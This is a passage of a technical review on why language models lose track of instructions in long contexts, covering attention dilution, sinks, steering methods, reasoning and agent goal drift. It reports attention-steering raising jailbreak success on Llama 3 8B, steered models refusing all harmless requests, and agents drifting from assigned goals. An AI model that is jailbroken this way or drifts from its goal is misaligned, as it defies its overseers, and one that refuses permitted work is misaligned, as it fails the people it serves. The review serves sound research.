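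Prompts that differed more left a bigger offset, but it didn't last longer. In layer 11 of the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the decay exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word. The offset between paraphrases faded a little more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

Other researchers describe the decline differently. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) compared the probabilities that a model gives the words of a poem under different prompts. It fitted the difference with an exponential curve that levels off at a floor:

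$$y = a e^{-bx} + c$$

Here $x$ is the position in the text, and $b$ is a decay rate, not a score advantage. Under this curve, the prompt's influence above $c$ shrinks by the same fraction with every token, and $c$ itself never disappears. Under a power law, the prompt's influence shrinks by the same fraction with every doubling of the distance and approaches zero. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the exponential covers only positions 10 to 100, was chosen on theoretical grounds, and describes output probabilities instead of hidden states.

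An average curve can also hide moments when early text matters a great deal. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed the first word of a model's reasoning, for example from "First" to "Alright", and kept the text after it the same. The effect on later predictions came in intermittent peaks, some more than 50 tokens after the changed word, and the model attended more to that word at those points. A rule such as ending a song with "Peace!" could therefore have little effect on the average token and still be followed, provided its influence returns when the song is about to end.

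### Direct and relayed influence

Xiang splits the offset into two paths. On the direct path, a token in the passage attends to the prompt. On the relayed path, it attends to another token in the passage that already carries information from the prompt. The first layer has no relayed path because the passage's tokens are still identical under both prompts.

In the untrained Pythia, relay carried 73% to 97% of the late offset beyond the first layer and barely faded with distance. The direct path faded with an exponent of about 0.7. Early in training, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens, relay began to lose information, and the exponents rose at the same time. By the end of training, the two paths partly cancelled each other, so their separate contributions no longer have a clear meaning.

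The theorem gives an upper limit on the offset in the final layer of a model with $L$ layers:

$$\text{offset} = O\!\left(\frac{P (\log t)^{L-1}}{t}\right)$$

The argument has three steps:

1. Modern transformers normalise their hidden states before computing attention, which keeps every score between some limits $-B$ and $B$. The prompt's advantage is therefore at most $2B$, and by the dilution formula its share at distance $t$ can't exceed $P e^{2B}/(P+t)$.
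2. The offset at any position in one layer is then at most a sum of three terms: a multiple of the offset at the same position one layer down, a multiple of the average offset over the passage so far, and a direct contribution proportional to $P/t$. The second term is relay.
3. In the first layer, only the direct contribution exists. Averaging a quantity that shrinks as $1/t$ gives one that shrinks as $(\log t)/t$, so each further layer can add one logarithm.

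The proof assumes that the hidden states never come too close to zero before normalisation. Xiang checked this on sample texts but didn't prove it.

As $t$ grows, $1/t$ eventually shrinks faster than any power of $\log t$ grows, so the prompt's influence vanishes if the later text stays the same. This limit is useless at practical lengths. For a 12-layer model at 1,000 tokens, $(\log t)^{11}$ alone is about 1.7 billion. The constant in front is also very large, because trained heads give some tokens far higher scores than others. Xiang estimates that the limit becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the early layers of the trained 160-million-parameter Pythia, the median gap was 17 to 18. For a 30-token prompt, $P e^{\Delta}$ is then roughly 0.7 to 2 billion tokens.

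The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models. Theory does better with untrained networks. Xiang exactly solved a simplified model in which every head attends uniformly, and it closely reproduced the decay in all 15 measured layers of the untrained 1-billion-parameter Pythia. In such a network, dilution and relay are enough to produce the forgetting.

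When a model writes freely, the prompt also survives in the text. Xiang trained a simple classifier to tell which of two prompts had produced a short window of generated words. After 512 tokens, it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 84% in Pythia 160M, where guessing would give 50%. Yet with the later text held fixed, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word. A model that starts in French apparently continues in French mostly because its own recent text is French. (The experiment covered only three scenes.)

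This suggests a difference between constraints that apply throughout a response and those that apply only at its end. A response in French or in capital letters contains constant reminders of the rule, whereas a required ending normally leaves no trace until the response is almost finished. Such reminders don't guarantee adherence, since compliance with the rule about capitals also fell in Mittal's experiment.

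### A steady decline or a series of steps

The two accounts of attention don't fit together easily. Under dilution, every new token, whoever wrote it, reduces an instruction's share of attention. In the conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, two copies of a model took turns, so their messages were probably of similar length. If attention were uniform, the instruction's share would then fall about as much during a reply as during the message that follows, but almost the whole fall came between replies.

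A plateau is possible if the head's preference for the system prompt grows just enough to offset the new tokens, or if the head gives little weight to the model's own words. A user's message might contain text that the head weights more heavily, such as a new question. Li and colleagues' explanation similarly depends on how far the new text departs from the old.

Xiang's experiments couldn't have detected steps, because each prompt was followed by one continuous passage with no turns. Xiang also measured hidden states across whole layers. In the first layer of the trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, where Xiang did examine attention, the prompt's share fell as $1/t$ on average but varied by about 30% above and below that trend. Li and colleagues' plateau comes from one of the 1,024 heads in their model, and the others may behave differently.

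More data support the steady decline, but none come from actual conversations. A direct test would record every attention head while a chat model processes two contexts of equal length, one extended by the user and the other by the model. The instruction's share of attention should differ between the two contexts if it matters who wrote the added text.

*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) casts doubt on length as the cause of drift. In its 2,116 conversations, models developed ideas under constraints and used at most 6.3% of their context windows. That rules out truncation, but not dilution, which depends on the number of competing tokens rather than the share of the window used. If attention were spread evenly, a 30-token instruction would receive 0.7% of it even in the shortest average context, 4,276 tokens. The paper's comparison of equally long proposals is better evidence. At every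 length, proposals from the "pressure" condition had become more complicated than those from neutral conversations, so something other than the amount of text must have contributed.

### High attention without much influence

Much of a model's attention goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that carry hardly any information. The most common sink is the first token of the text. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

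Sinks seem to be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they limit how much tokens mix, so that a small change in the text doesn't disturb everything after it. It finds stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks without some of those components, so sinks have no universal cause.

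Attention sinks complicate any measurement of attention to an instruction at the start of a context. Li and colleagues add up the attention weights from the first position onward. A sink usually sits at that position, so their "attention to the system prompt" may include much attention to a nearly meaningless token. However, sinks don't appear to start the forgetting. In Pythia 160M, the prompt's trace began to fade faster before training step 512, but the first token still received at most 0.3% of attention at step 1,000.

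Other tokens also receive attention without visible effect. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that commas, articles and line breaks at least 65 tokens back receive about a sixth of the attention that doesn't go to sinks, although this attention matched none of the operations the researchers had identified. They inferred this from attention patterns and didn't disable any heads to check.

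Removing text and seeing what changes measures its influence more directly than attention does. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention-based methods identify the sources of some models' answers accurately but are badly wrong for others. Removal is more dependable but requires another run of the model for each piece of text. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compared the two approaches. Words that distorted a model's predictions received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, yet suppressing the words with the highest attention worked poorly. Researchers had to remove words one at a time to find the harmful ones.

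Xiang reached a similar conclusion for prompts. Attention to the prompt predicted how fast its trace faded only during a short period early in training. Before that, the measure missed prompt information relayed through other tokens, and afterwards it was dominated by attention sinks, tokens that draw attention regardless of their content. A falling attention share is therefore weak evidence that an instruction has lost influence. More attention isn't always a good sign either, since Qi and colleagues found more attention to the constraints in wrong answers than in correct ones.

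### Restoring attention as a causal test

Researchers can get around this problem by changing attention and watching what happens. To each score that a later token gave the prompt, Xiang added

$$b = s \ln\frac{n}{P}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text so far and $s$ sets the strength. This is the slowly growing advantage that the dilution formula calls for. At full strength ($s = 1$), it would hold the prompt's share at about half in a head that otherwise attends uniformly, however long the text became.

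The fading nearly stopped. In the untrained Pythia 160M, the exponents fell from 0.35–0.71, depending on the layer, to 0.10 or less. In the trained model, they fell from 0.56–0.98 to 0.11–0.29.

A change this large might simply damage the model, so Xiang also ran a control that gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. This table shows the results for layer 11 of the trained model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher values are worse.

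| Strength | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | baseline | 0.65 | baseline |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt had much more effect than boosting other text, which is good evidence that dilution contributes to the fading in this model. Boosting other text probably had some effect because the words right after a prompt already contain information from it. Tuning the boost separately for each attention head removed the fading completely but raised perplexity by at least 140%, and a model disrupted that much may no longer work in the same way.

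Xiang then tested whether the boost improved adherence by giving chat versions of Qwen2.5 the system prompt "answer only in French". The share of responses that stayed entirely in French over 2,048 generated tokens rose from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model with the boost at half strength. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

The boost also made the model discuss its instruction more often. In the larger model, the share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Xiang had forced every response to a fixed length, so much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended. In conversations where replies could end naturally, the extra discussion was mostly limited to the first reply.

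A constant boost with the same average strength worked about as well as the growing one. When a user wrote in English for eight turns, the model stayed in French throughout in 78% of conversations without a boost. The figure was 84% or 91% with the growing boost, depending on strength, and 84% or 88% with the matching constant boosts. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so a single conversation changes the figure by about three percentage points, and none of these differences is statistically significant. The two kinds of boost were also quite similar, since at the higher strength, 0.25, the growing boost rises by only 0.75 when the context becomes 20 times longer. Xiang concludes that the extra attention helps whether it grows or stays constant, and the experiment can't support a stronger conclusion.

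### Steering methods compared

Several methods raise attention to instructions while a model runs, without retraining it. Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention in each head from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weight on everything else to match. A smaller $k$ raises the share more.

PASTA, an earlier method, multiplies the attention weight of all text except the instruction by 0.01 in selected heads, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Choosing the heads takes many trial runs. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), applies to every head, but only when the instruction's share of attention is below a target, usually 10%. It then multiplies the instruction's weight by the target divided by the current share. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following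 by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds the same constant to the instruction's scores in every head, which multiplies its weight by up to 20.

Applied to the earlier example, a 30-token instruction with 2% of uniform attention among 1,530 tokens, the methods differ a great deal in strength:

| Method and setting | Share after steering |
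|---|---|
| SpotLight, target 10% | 9% |
| Xiang's boost, half strength | 12% |
| Split-softmax, $k = 0.5$ | 14% |
| InstABoost, multiplier 19 | 28% |
| PASTA, in the selected heads | 67% |

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives in 16-turn conversations. One repeated the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference. All three methods improved adherence to the system prompt but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax gave equal or better adherence than the alternatives. It did best early in the conversation, while repetition did better later. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but not in extended conversations.

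SpotLight raised joint compliance on IFEval in all seven open models tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, by 5 to 11 percentage points (about 8 on average). PASTA's effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3. Venkateswaran and Contractor first had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task. They then used IFEval's loose check, which is less suitable for required endings.

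Guardieiro and colleagues tested the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. These are the average success rates:

| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Jailbreaking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Question answering | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
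| Avoiding toxicity | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The paper reports that InstABoost never does worse than the instruction alone, though its toxicity score is two points lower, well within the margin of error. The impressive jailbreaking result is weak evidence about attention, because shifting the model's hidden states in a random direction scored 82.5% on the same tasks. Disrupting the model may be enough to jailbreak it. The gains on personas and emotions are more convincing, but those tasks use short prompts with no long history.

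### What steering takes away

Attention gained by an instruction has to come from somewhere else, and the task is an obvious loser. Guardieiro and colleagues model this as a competition between rules. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply at some step, a boost of $B$ multiplies the force needed to override the instruction by

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule and nine others, boosting the instruction rule by a multiplier $e^B$ of 19 means that overriding the instruction takes 2.8 times as much force. The boost also cuts the weight of each other rule from 1/10 to 1/28, including rules that carry the user's question.

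In their example with SpotLight, the model had to express sadness while answering "How do you define art?" With a target of 20%, it defined art in a sad tone. With 40%, it described feeling sad and never defined art. InstABoost's answer stayed relevant even at a multiplier of 19. The echo in Xiang's experiment may be a milder form of SpotLight's failure at 40%.

PASTA failed more harmfully in Venkateswaran and Contractor's refusal tests, where models were told to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Two models steered with PASTA refused every harmless request as well. Models steered with SpotLight also refused more harmless requests as its target rose. SpotLight uses more memory and took 33% longer on IFEval with Llama 3.1 8B. Users can apply it only to models whose internals they can modify.

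When a model is steered to attend more to one part of its input, some of the extra attention may come from sinks. *Inherited Heads* (2026) steered models that process speech toward one segment of a recording. With a boost of 2, 82% of the attention that segment gained came from the other segments, as intended. With a boost of 5, only 17% did, while 42% came from the text prompt and 41% from the sink. A strong boost therefore changes much more than the balance between the chosen segment and the others, and some of its effect could come from weakening the sink. The researchers suggest testing this by altering the sink alone, but they didn't run that test.

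Redirecting a model's attention isn't enough by itself to improve the model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) steered attention toward words such as articles and prepositions, on the theory that they pass information along a text. The attention moved as planned, but the effect was absent, negative or marginal. Steering attention toward instructions does produce gains, which suggests that the instructions' content matters.

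Those gains don't establish that dilution causes the original failures, because extra attention could help a model follow a rule whatever had weakened it. SpotLight's test on five-turn conversations comes closest to separating dilution from other causes. Without steering, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% from the first turn to the last. With SpotLight it fell by 9.3%, even though the method kept the instructions' share of attention at 9% or more in every head throughout. Some heads may have started well above that level and lost attention anyway. If they didn't, about half of the decline came from something other than a shrinking share of attention.

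## Long reasoning and long outputs

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between reading an instruction and giving its answer. That text can dilute attention to the instruction, as a pasted document would. But the model can also use its reasoning to check a draft against the instruction and to restate it, which puts a copy closer to the answer. Experiments have found both that reasoning can weaken an instruction's effect and that it can strengthen it.

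### Adherence with and without reasoning

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning. For the latter, the prompt told the model to think step by step about the constraints, then answer under a separate label. The study used IFEval, with its loose check, and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that chain or nest constraints. A response that fails one ComplexBench constraint automatically fails any others that depend on it.

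In the published results, reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 12 of the 13 models and every model's score on ComplexBench. IFEval scores fell by an average of 5.6 points across all 13 models, but the drops varied widely. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%. Only Mixtral's IFEval score rose, by 3.4 points.

Some of the drop may come from the extra wording in the prompt. Models with built-in reasoning don't need that wording, and their losses were small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own reasoning mode cost 0.4 points on IFEval, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, the related model without built-in reasoning. (R1 also had different training, so its gap isn't purely an effect of reasoning.)

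One of the printed examples also raises doubts about the scoring. The prompt asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. The final haiku has no commas, but the response counts as a failure because the reasoning contained commas. The reasoning was also mostly in English, so by the same standard the response should have failed the Italian-only rule, but it passed.

The researchers read the IFEval responses and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what had changed. Reasoning sometimes helped a model override a habit. For example, one letter had to end with a phone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a full stop after the number when it answered directly, but omitted the full stop when it reasoned first.

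In other cases, the model planned the content carefully but neglected a simple rule or added something unnecessary. For one prompt, it had to write a hotel advertisement without commas and begin by repeating the request. The direct answer repeated only the request, but the answer with reasoning also copied the instruction to repeat it, which contained a comma.

### Gains on some constraints, losses on others

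*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* offers a cleaner comparison because it tests each Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights and task wording the same and scoring only the final answer. With reasoning on, the share of IFEval prompts for which the model met every constraint fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points across the five model sizes.

Those small averages are the net result of many changes in both directions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8% of prompts newly passed with reasoning on and 5.4% newly failed. Across all five sizes, 10% to 20% of prompts changed result, though some might have changed after any small edit to the input.

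The study sorts the constraints into three groups. This table shows how reasoning changed the pass rate, in percentage points, first for all answers and then only for pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other:

| Group | Examples | All answers | Similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Total words, letter counts, first word of a given paragraph | +5.3 | +3.6 |
| Precision | No commas, all capitals, exact ending, response language | −8.5 | −1.8 |
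| Neutral | JSON, forbidden words, number of bullet points | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The split in Qwen3 is partly circular because the constraints were grouped after the Qwen3 results were known. Four Hunyuan models provide a better test, since the groups stayed fixed for them. Reasoning improved their compliance with planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and worsened compliance with precision constraints by 5.3 to 9.6. Overall, three of these models improved and one stayed level, so the same pattern can produce a gain or a loss depending on the model and the mix of constraints.

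The evidence on individual constraints is less settled. Li, Yu and colleagues list wrapping a response in quotation marks among the things that reasoning helps with, but here it got worse. The losses on commas don't necessarily contradict Mittal, who found that a comma ban held up almost perfectly when a prompt gained a second task. One of Mittal's models, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, but it reasoned both with and without the second task, so its steady score doesn't show how reasoning affects the ban.

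The table suggests that longer answers account for much of the precision loss, since each extra sentence is another chance to write a comma. Reasoning made the average answer 11 to 67 words longer, although the median barely changed except in the smallest model. However, comparing only answers of similar length excludes more than half of the pairs, including all those in which reasoning changed the length most. Unnecessary commentary that breaks a rule is also part of the harm, so the loss of about two points probably underestimates the total effect of reasoning.

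Models often break a rule after reasoning about it. The study used another small model to score how closely the most relevant passage of each reasoning trace matched the constraint. For planning constraints, this score barely correlated with success (about 0.02). It was highest, at 2.82, in the 39 cases where reasoning turned a pass into a failure, compared with 0.99 where the model passed both with and without reasoning. These failures are hard to explain as forgetting, though the group is small and the score measures only relevance.

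Some of the difference between the modes also appears before the model writes any reasoning, so distance from the instruction can't explain that part. The study used activation patching to copy internal activity from the mode that passed into the mode that failed, only while the model was processing the prompt. The average patch fixed 32% to 58% of precision failures, depending on model size, and 14% to 40% of planning failures. However, the patch could have worked by changing the reasoning that followed.

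Evidence from newer models also suggests that reasoning helps with complicated combinations of constraints. *IFHierBench* (2026) arranges constraints in trees. Of seven models, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept more than trivial accuracy on trees three levels deep, and both ran at high reasoning effort. The paper attributes their accuracy to explicit reasoning about the tree. That is plausible, but both are also strong models. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same models with reasoning reduced or turned off.

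### Using reasoning selectively

Reasoning helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so Li, Yu and colleagues tested two ways of using it only where it helps. In the first, the model decided from the instruction whether to reason. In the second, a separate classifier decided. They trained the classifier on half of the prompts to predict whether reasoning would improve that model's answer. They also tried putting corrected examples in the prompt and having the model check its answer and revise it if necessary, which is called self-reflection.

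These are averages of the published IFEval scores for the 13 models:

| Method | Average score | Models that beat their own direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8% | – |
| Reasoning | 58.2% | 1 |
| Reasoning with examples | 49.3% | 2 |
| Reasoning with self-reflection | 62.4% | 7 |
| Model decides | 57.5% | 1 |
| Classifier decides | 63.1% | 3 |

The paper recommends the classifier as the most consistent method, but it measures improvement against a baseline that uses reasoning on every prompt. Compared with no reasoning, the classifier helped only three models. This comparison is rough because the classifier's scores come from the half of the prompts not used to train it. For short prompts with simple rules, turning reasoning off would have used less compute and usually worked at least as well.

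The paper also describes the examples as giving modest improvements, although they lowered the average by nearly nine points and Llama 3.1 70B's score by almost 33. Self-reflection worked well with the stronger models but made the smallest Llama and Qwen models worse, and it needs a second run of the model. It also lowered most scores on ComplexBench, where letting the model decide whether to reason improved every score compared with always reasoning. However, models tended to choose reasoning too often, including for prompts where it didn't help.

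### Too little attention to constraints, or too much

Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints. To measure this, they had GPT-4o mark the set $C$ of constraint tokens in each prompt. For each token $t$ of the answer, they averaged the attention weights $a_j$ over all heads in layer $l$, and then over the constraint tokens:

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

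Averaging $\alpha$ over the whole answer gives a figure $\bar\beta$ for each layer. The attention drop is the figure for the direct answer minus the figure for the answer after reasoning:

$$\Delta\beta = \bar\beta_{\text{direct}} - \bar\beta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

Attention to the constraints dropped in most cases, but the measure isn't adjusted for length, so dilution made a drop close to inevitable. With uniform attention, adding 500 tokens of reasoning to a 300-token context would cut the figure from 1/300 to 1/800, even though the model's preference for the constraints hadn't changed.

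Comparing only the responses with reasoning is more informative. In two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the drop was larger on average where reasoning had hurt adherence than where it had helped. Longer traces probably don't explain that gap, because trace length was almost unrelated to the change in adherence. The correlation on IFEval was 0.08 and 0.00 in those two models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 in the other 11.

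Qi and colleagues found that the model gave more attention to constraints in failed responses than in successful ones. This seems to be the opposite of what Li, Yu and colleagues found, but Qi and colleagues counted wrong answers to maths problems as failures, while Li, Yu and colleagues counted broken constraints. Both results make sense if the constraint and the problem compete for attention, because too little attention to the constraint should lead the model to break it, and too much should lead to a wrong answer.

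The two measures can also move in opposite directions for the same model behavior. For the second measure, Qi and colleagues divide the constraint's share of the most-attended tokens by its share of the whole context. Suppose the context grows from 600 to 2,400 tokens, and a 30-token constraint's share of attention and its share of the most-attended tokens both fall from 10% to 5%. The first measure, attention per constraint token, halves from 0.33% to 0.17%. The second doubles from 2 to 4, because the constraint's share of the context falls even more, from 5% to 1.25%.

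Neither result shows that attention causes the failures. Recording both measures, along with rule-following and correctness, for the same set of responses would at least test the competition account. If that account is right, attention on the constraint should be lowest in responses that answer correctly but break the rule, and highest in those that answer incorrectly but follow it.

### Longer reasoning or harder problems

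Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, argue that longer reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, contains 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. They tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of its responses. They also divided three models' responses into six groups by reasoning length, and adherence fell from the shortest group to the longest.

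Harder problems call for longer reasoning, and the models followed constraints less often on the harder sets. Sorting responses by length therefore can't show whether length or difficulty caused the lower compliance. The experiment also limited responses to 16,384 tokens, so the model may have reached the limit before giving an answer in some of the longest responses.

Fu and colleagues found that fewer responses both solved the problem and followed the rules than did only one of these. This can happen without a trade-off, though they see it as another sign of one. One of the models they analysed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, solved 36% of the problems and met all the constraints 22% of the time. If the two were unrelated, 8% of responses would do both, 28% would only solve the problem and 14% would only follow the rules.

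Their interventions are stronger evidence, because they change the reasoning while the problems stay the same:

- They forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. As the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight, the share of constraints it met on primary-school problems fell steadily. Difficulty can't explain this, but making a model continue after it has finished may derail it in ways that ordinary long reasoning doesn't.
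- They gave the same model further training with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met every constraint on 19.0% of problems, compared with 14.3% at 8,000, a difference of 20 problems out of 420. Its average maths score rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. The limit affected what the model learned as well as how much it wrote.
- They repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Joint compliance in Qwen3-32B rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Repetition brings the rule closer to the answer, but a reminder could help whatever had caused the failures.

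How a model was trained to reason may matter as much as how long its reasoning is. Qi and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval. The standard chat version scored 83.5%, a version trained on long reasoning examples scored 69.9%, and one trained to reason by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) scored 82.6%. Reasoning training can thus make a model follow instructions less well even when a particular trace is short.

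Another way to control for difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial counting questions surrounded by irrelevant details. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. The researchers collected five responses per question, ranked them by reasoning length, and calculated accuracy at each rank. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from about 70% for the shortest reasoning to 30% for the longest. In many traces, the model considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

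This design holds the question constant, but the model still determines the length of each trace, and it may write more because it has already gone wrong. The researchers also tried to control the amount of reasoning with token budgets and prompt words such as "think harder". Claude Opus 4's accuracy still fell, from nearly 100% to about 85–90%, but DeepSeek-R1's steep drop disappeared. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with larger budgets. The budgets changed the actual length only modestly, so they are an imperfect test, but the harm clearly depends on the model.

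The effect of long reasoning also depends on the prompt, and it seems most harmful when the prompt contains distractors that are tempting to reason about. On ordinary arithmetic, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew, even on GSM-IC, where each problem contains one irrelevant sentence. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same ranking method on four benchmarks. Longer answers were better on two and worse on two without distractors, but worse on all four when the prompt included distractors that closely resembled relevant material.

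Very short reasoning can be a problem too. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each reasoning trace with the average length of traces that reached a correct answer to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that were very easy or very hard for the model. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when the trace was near or slightly below that average length, and it fell as traces got shorter or longer than that.

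A long series of steps isn't necessarily difficult, either. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) varied only the number of steps in a simple logical chain. Most of the 16 models tested still had perfect scores at 128 steps, including all five that normally answer without a reasoning trace. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model fell to 85%.

These same-question comparisons all measure whether the answer is right, so they don't show how length affects adherence to a formatting rule. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more reasoning tokens after its answer had last changed, and that stopping early could save about 500 tokens per question with a 2% loss of accuracy. Stopping early would therefore be a good way to test whether distance from the instruction matters. If it does, adherence should improve on the same prompts,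 with almost no change in the quality of the reasoning.

### Constraints spread through a long output

Long answers create the same distance without a separate reasoning trace. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing texts of five to 500 sections, such as novels, diaries and collections of code. In one test, certain sections had to begin with a given letter, include a given keyword and follow a given theme. Most models followed these constraints in texts of up to 50 sections. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had constraints, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer correct sections in that task than in the 200-section one.

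The models were mostly small or from 2024 and early 2025, and many failures have a simpler cause than a lost constraint. The models didn't write the sections. No model completed a request for more than 50. When the researchers asked for a 100-section story without the extra constraints, the models wrote far less than that:

| Model | Average sections | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 176 |
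| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1,198 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 959 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 | 1,854 |
| LongWriter-8B | 45.0 | 6,320 |

If the 100 constrained sections were evenly spread across the 500, a model that wrote only the first 200 sections and followed every rule in them would get about 40 of the 100 right. The 40% ceiling therefore doesn't show that models lose track of constraints late in a text. Showing that would require scoring only the sections the model wrote.

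He and colleagues mainly study volatility, which is how much the length varies when a model answers the same prompt five times. They measure it by dividing the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean. The ratio was 45.4% for LongWriter-8B, which was trained to write long texts. It was only 1.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model consistently wrote two sections out of 100. A low ratio therefore means little unless the model also comes close to the requested length.

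A model that ends a story after 176 words is more likely following a habit of stopping at a typical response length than running out of context. The paper attributes early stopping to context overflow, in which the growing text pushes the prompt out of the window, but 176 words are too few to do that. It also mentions a bias toward typical lengths in the training data as a possible cause.

They also tracked attention to the constraints while two Qwen2.5 models wrote a 40-section diary, using the same measure as Li, Yu and colleagues. Attention rose sharply at the start of each new section. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the 7-billion-parameter model, an unusually large peak came just before the model skipped to the final section. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and it is unclear whether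 the changes in attention caused the failures or resulted from them. If attention to the prompt rises whenever a model begins a section, the peaks will disappear once the model stops producing new sections, whatever the reason.

He and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing how the software picks tokens. They blocked the end-of-sequence token until the last section and made the next section's title much more probable once the current section was long enough. Qwen2.5-7B's average output in the 100-section task rose from 445 words to 15,651, so stopping too soon was evidently a large part of the problem. Because the software also kept track of the sections, the result doesn't show that the model could have followed the plan on its own.

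Longer requests in this benchmark are also harder because they ask for more sections and constrain more of them. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could ask for 500 sections every time, constrain only one of them, and use the same software to make sure that every section exists. Moving the constraint from section 10 to section 400 would then increase how much text the model writes before it has to apply the constraint, while the size of the request stays the same.

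## Long conversations and agent runs

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a search engine. Every command it issues stays in the context, along with every result, document and earlier answer. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single run in some recent benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. An instruction in the first message then competes with much more text than in the song prompt, and much of that text is a record of what the model has already done.

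The record of an agent's earlier steps affects its later ones because models tend to continue text in keeping with what came before. By the hundredth step, the context may contain one statement of the goal and 99 examples of how the agent behaves. To use invented numbers, suppose the instruction makes a model 1,000 times as likely to follow the goal as to depart from it, and each earlier departure in the transcript halves those odds. Ten departures would make the odds about even. Steps that follow the goal would push the odds the other way, so a long history could also make a model more reliable.

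### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift occurs when an agent departs over many steps from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell shares. The stocks fell into two groups, one suited to each goal, so the agent couldn't serve both goals with the same money.

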